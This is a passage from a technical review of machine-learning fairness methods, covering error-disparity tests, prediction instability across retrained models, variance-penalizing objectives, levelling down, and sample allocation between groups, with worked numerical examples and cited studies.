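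For a trait such as age, the program puts the test samples in order of age and keeps a running total of their signed errors, after subtracting the overall mean error. If error has nothing to do with age, the total wanders around zero. If the model predicts too high for the young and too low for the old, it climbs and then falls back. For n samples whose errors have standard deviation σ, the test statistic is

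largest absolute running total / (σ√n)

and a value above 1.358 is significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose there are 400 samples, σ is 0.5, and predictions average 0.1 too high for the younger half and 0.1 too low for the older half. The running total peaks at about 200 × 0.1 = 20, and dividing by 0.5 × √400 gives 2, well above the limit.

To compare spread, the program removes any difference in averages it has found and repeats the test on the squared errors. It then picks the trait with the strongest result, splits the samples where that result peaks, and searches each part again, correcting for the number of tests. It can find the exact age at which errors change, unlike programs that need age bands.

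Debelak compared the running-total test with a version that shuffles samples and with SliceLine, an earlier program that looks for subgroups with high loss. The table gives results for simulated sets of 500 samples with five yes-or-no traits.

| | False alarms when no trait matters | Detection when one trait shifts errors by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FairTree, running total | 3.1% | 93.5% |
| FairTree, shuffling | 4.0% | 9.0% |
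| SliceLine, tuned for sensitivity | 25.6% | 33.9% |
| SliceLine, default setting | 0% | 0% |

The comparison favours FairTree's running total, because SliceLine received only squared errors. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.2 raises the mean squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29, so SliceLine had a much weaker signal to detect.

The running-total test also correctly identified the type of difference in 89% of cases where only the average differed, 83% where only the spread differed and 80% where both did. It was weaker with small groups, and detected only 31.5% of shifts of 0.25 that affected 50 of the 500 samples. It was also less reliable when traits were correlated. When errors depended on an essay's topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, the test identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of cases.

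In a trial on census records, Debelak added 0.35 to a model's predictions for everyone under 25. He also added random noise to its predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. The running-total test found both faults but labelled each as a difference in both average and spread, probably because small differences become statistically significant in a large sample. The shuffling version labelled both correctly. When he grouped ages into decades, the program put the break at 35 instead of 25.

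Debelak suggests that a difference in average error calls for a change in training, while a difference in spread often calls for more data. The second suggestion is less safe because FairTree uses "variance" to mean the spread of errors within a subgroup after a single training run, which combines retraining variance with noise. It also includes bias if the model is consistently too high for some members and too low for others. More samples would reduce only the retraining variance. FairTree doesn't separate these causes, so it is better at finding where a model does badly than at explaining why. A learning curve for the subgroup can help to separate them.

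### Unstable predictions for individuals

Retraining variance affects individual predictions as well as the group's average. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models to predict reoffending, each on a different resample of the same records. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant, but for another, half predicted reoffending and half did not, so that person's result depended on which model the developer kept.

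They measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree. If B models include B₁ that answer yes and B₀ that answer no,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If 101 models split 80 to 21, self-consistency is 0.67. An even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value. In one test on the reoffending data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

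Self-consistency does not depend on the true outcome, so it does not measure error, and all the models might agree on a wrong answer. An analyst with only one trained model can compute the spread of its errors but not its self-consistency. An audit of group errors can therefore miss low self-consistency. In the reoffending data, racial groups had almost identical self-consistency, even though many individual predictions were close to arbitrary.

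Cooper and colleagues propose letting many models vote and giving no prediction when self-consistency falls below a limit, such as 0.75. In census data, this reduced the gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The error rate was 8% for people who got a prediction and close to 40% for those who did not, compared with 17% for single models. After voting, most of the standard fairness datasets they tested showed little difference between groups.

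That finding needs some caution, because the gaps exclude people for whom the models gave no prediction. Somebody still has to decide those cases, which made up almost half of the total in the reoffending data with one version of the method. The choice of data preparation may matter too. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, ordinary logistic regression had a false-positive gap of only 2.1 points between White and non-White defendants before any voting. In *On Fairness and Stability*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and Stoyanovich (2022) used a version of the same records and found racial gaps of 11.6 to 16.9 points for six types of model, averaged over ten runs.

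Arif Khan and colleagues argue that instability sometimes makes a model fairer. They retrained each type of model 200 times to predict employment in the US state of Georgia. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network were both about 82% accurate. The forest was stable but predicted employment 19% more often for Black women than for White men. The network was less stable, especially for Black women, but its predicted employment rates for the two groups differed by only 2%.

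The formula for right-or-wrong predictions shows how instability could have such an effect, but this comparison doesn't establish that it did, since the two models differ in many other ways. Even if instability did have this effect, a fairer average would do little for someone whose result depended on chance. Averaging many models or collecting more samples would make predictions steadier. If that revealed a consistent bias against a group, the developer could address it directly.

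### Training objectives that limit the spread

Developers can also change what training minimizes. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed the best-known alternatives to the average loss, often for reasons other than fairness. In the formulas below, L is the average loss, V is the variance of the loss over samples, Lⱼ is the loss of group j, and pⱼ is that group's share of the samples.

Duchi and Namkoong (2019), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, wanted models that would perform reliably on new data. Their starting point was

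L + r√V

where r gets smaller as the amount of data grows. This is hard to minimize directly, because adding the penalty can create many false minima. They therefore minimize the highest average loss that anyone could produce by giving some training samples more weight and others less, within a limit set by r. No weight may be negative. As long as that restriction has no effect, the result equals L + r√V.

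Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, wanted models that would still work in new conditions, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. They penalize the variance of the group losses:

Σ Lⱼ + β × (variance of the Lⱼ)

Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train networks to minimize the highest group loss Lⱼ. They found that this method does little for a large network that fits every training sample, because the training loss is then near zero in every group. Combining the method with stronger limits on the network's flexibility raised accuracy in the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points in their experiments.

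Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices, such as phones. Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, treat each device as a group and minimize

Σ pⱼ Lⱼ^(q + 1) / (q + 1)

When q is 0, the objective is the ordinary average loss, and a larger q puts more emphasis on devices with high loss. The variance of accuracy across devices, used as the measure of fairness, fell by 45% on average while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

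### When equality helps nobody

A penalty on variance can reward a developer for making good predictions worse. Suppose training minimizes L + λV, where L is the mean absolute error and V is the variance of the absolute errors. Model B, with ninety errors of 1 degree and ten of 11, has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, so its score is 2 + 9λ. A model that is wrong by 3 degrees on every sample scores 3, which is lower, and therefore better, if λ is above 1/9. Choosing that model is a trade-off, because ten samples improve by 8 degrees and ninety get worse by 2. If λ is above 1, the penalty can also reward levelling down, which means making some predictions worse without improving any. A model that is wrong by 11 degrees on every sample then scores better than model B, although ninety samples get worse by 10 degrees and the other ten stay the same.

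The table shows the scores under several objectives for the case where all of model B's large errors are in one of ten regions. Lower scores are better.

| Objective | Model B | 3 degrees everywhere | 11 degrees everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| L + λV, λ = 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 11 |
| L + λV, λ = 2 | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| Duchi and Namkoong, r = 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Worst-group loss | 11 | 3 | 11 |
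| Federated objective, q = 1 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |

If a developer could achieve an error of 3 degrees everywhere, no objective in the table would lead them to choose 11. Levelling down becomes a risk when nothing can improve the worst region, for instance because its 11-degree error is all noise. Suppose the developer can only raise the error x in the other nine regions, which starts at 1 degree. The variance is then 0.09 × (11 − x)², and the score is lowest at x = 11 − 5/λ. Levelling down therefore lowers the score once λ exceeds 0.5. With λ = 1, the score is lowest when the error in those nine regions is raised to 6 degrees.

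Mittelstadt and colleagues, who favour minimum standards over strict equality, object that methods which enforce equal performance often do so by making results worse for the better-off group, and sometimes for everyone. In medicine, a developer could equalize the rate of missed cancers by making the model miss more of them in the group where it had missed fewer.

Minimizing the worst-group loss also answers the objection, because raising the loss of a better-served group can never improve the score. The same is true of the federated objective and of Duchi and Namkoong's reweighting, where no weight is negative. Penalizing the standard deviation directly lacks this protection. In the example with one bad region, raising the error in the other regions improves the score once r is above 3.

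Worst-group training also has weaknesses. In the table, model B and a model with an error of 11 degrees on every sample get the same worst-group score, so a developer needs the average error to break the tie. A model with an error of 10.9 degrees on every sample would score better than model B, even though its error is 9.9 degrees larger on ninety samples and only 0.1 degrees smaller on the other ten. And if the worst group's error is mostly noise, training concentrates on a group whose predictions it can't improve. Adjusting each group's loss for difficulty can reduce this last problem, provided that better data could not remove the difficulty.

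### Attempts on epidemic and city forecasts

Levelling down also happens in practice. *DemOpts* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2024) tried to equalize errors in a neural network's forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties. At each training step, it fits a regression of the loss on the counties' racial and ethnic make-up. If a group's share is significantly associated with the loss, with coefficient β, it multiplies each county's loss by 1 + |β| × (the group's share). Because the formula ignores the sign of β, it gives extra weight to a group's counties whether their forecasts are worse or better than others'.

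The network was trained on 207 days of data from 2020 and tested on 49. The table shows the average loss per 1,000 residents, with counties labelled by their largest group.

| Counties | Number | Ordinary training | DemOpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.48 | 2.94 |
| Black | 127 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.78 | 3.71 |
| White | 2,825 | 2.55 | 3.91 |
| All counties | 3,084 | 2.47 | 3.80 |

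Forecasts got worse for all four groups, and the overall average loss rose by 54%. Awasthi and colleagues count this as an improvement in fairness because the groups' losses became closer in relative terms. For example, the loss in Black counties rose from 24% to 41% of the loss in White counties. The difference between Asian and White counties was no longer statistically significant, but with only six Asian counties, this is weak evidence of equality.

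The results are less favourable on other measures. The largest gap between groups stayed at 2.30, and the gap between Black and White counties grew from 1.95 to 2.30. The between-group variance fell from 1.14 to 0.81 if all four groups count equally, but rose from 0.16 to 0.21 if each group is weighted by its number of counties. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their method works by raising errors and consider the increases small enough to accept. It is hard to see who benefits from them, because errors rose even for Hispanic and White counties, which had the worst forecasts to begin with.

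Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a better trade-off in *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, a study that predicted travel demand across Chicago. A standard network predicted too much demand in the centre and too little in the south, where many Black residents live. If the city relied on these predictions, it might send too few vehicles to the south.

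Networks of this kind combine information from neighbouring areas, which can spread an error from one area to the next. Zhuang and colleagues let the network use its errors during training to adjust the strength of the links between areas. They also penalised the network when neighbouring areas had similar errors. Their method doesn't use data on race, so a city could apply it where the law or privacy rules restrict such data. Their fairness measures improved by 48%, while error rose by 9%.

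One of those measures is the sum of the absolute correlations between the errors and the Black and White shares of the population. Adding random noise to the predictions could lower it without helping anyone. But noise that raised the standard deviation of the errors by 9% would reduce each correlation by only about 8%, so noise alone is unlikely to explain an improvement of 48%. Zhuang and colleagues also report that the new network reduced the cluster of errors in the city centre. But average error rose by 9%, which means that predictions elsewhere got worse. A table of each area's errors before and after the change would show whether the people who gained were the ones who had been badly served.

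Predictions can become fairer without becoming less accurate. In one of the San Diego traffic tests of FairTP, average error and the gap between districts both fell. This can happen when the original model had avoidable error, so a developer should look for such error before accepting a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

### The cost of learning from limited data

A developer who has chosen a trade-off may not achieve it, because a small dataset can shift error from one group to another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this problem for two groups that must share one linear model (US lending law is commonly understood to require a shared model). The paper starts from the fairness–accuracy frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model lowers either group's error, or the gap between the two errors, without raising another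 of the three.

A model on this frontier can still be a case of levelling down, because a smaller gap counts as an advantage even when both groups have higher errors. This can happen when one group has much more noise, so that its error is higher even under its own best model. Fallah and colleagues give a condition that rules it out, which always holds when the groups have equal noise. The developer can then reach every point on the frontier by choosing a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimizing

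w × (error of group 1) + (1 − w) × (error of group 2)

Suppose a model has a single input and uses the same slope for both groups. The best slope is 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2, and the mean square of the input is 1 in group 1 and 4 in group 2. A slope that is off by d adds d² to group 1's mean squared error and 4d² to group 2's. If the developer weights the groups equally, the best shared slope is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 2.6. This is closer to group 2's best slope because the same deviation in slope adds four times as much error in group 2.

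With limited data, the developer might estimate the slope as 2.7 instead.

| | Avoidable error, slope 2.6 | Avoidable error, slope 2.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.56 | 2.89 | +0.33 |
| Group 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Equal-weight average | 1.60 | 1.625 | +0.025 |

The average error hardly changes, but group 1's error rises more than ten times as much as the average, while group 2's falls. Near the best slope, each group's error changes roughly in proportion to the mistake in the slope, but these changes cancel in the weighted average, which rises only with the square of the mistake. Fallah and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general, and that at most one group can benefit from a given estimation mistake. A developer who looks only at the weighted average would therefore miss most of the effect.

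Collecting equal numbers of samples from each group does not ensure equal prediction error. The same mistake in the slope causes larger errors, on average, in the group whose inputs vary more. If the inputs have the same spread in both groups and the developer knows that spread, the expected error is the same for both, even when one group supplies far more samples.

How a developer should divide a fixed number of samples depends on what is already known. A lender may have application forms from everyone but repayment records from only a few borrowers. It then knows how the inputs vary, and with one input the best ratio of sample sizes is

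n₁ / n₂ = (w × σ₁ × s₁) / ((1 − w) × σ₂ × s₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each group and s the root mean square of its input. In the slope example, with equal weights and equal noise, s is 1 and 2, so a third of the samples should come from group 1.

If the developer must also use the same small sample to estimate how the inputs vary, this adds error that grows as the groups' ideal models become more different. The best division of the sample then moves towards equal numbers from each group, even if the developer gives one group more weight. In simulations with known input spread, the best share for one group was about 71%, close to the 73% the theory predicted. When the spread was unknown, the best share moved towards 50% as the groups became more different.

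These results come from mathematics and simulated data. The exact formulas apply to linear models with squared loss, though Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression. A developer can check any model for the problem by retraining it on resampled data and recording each group's error each time. If the groups' errors move in opposite directions from run to run while the average stays steady, the dataset is too small for training to produce the chosen trade-off reliably.
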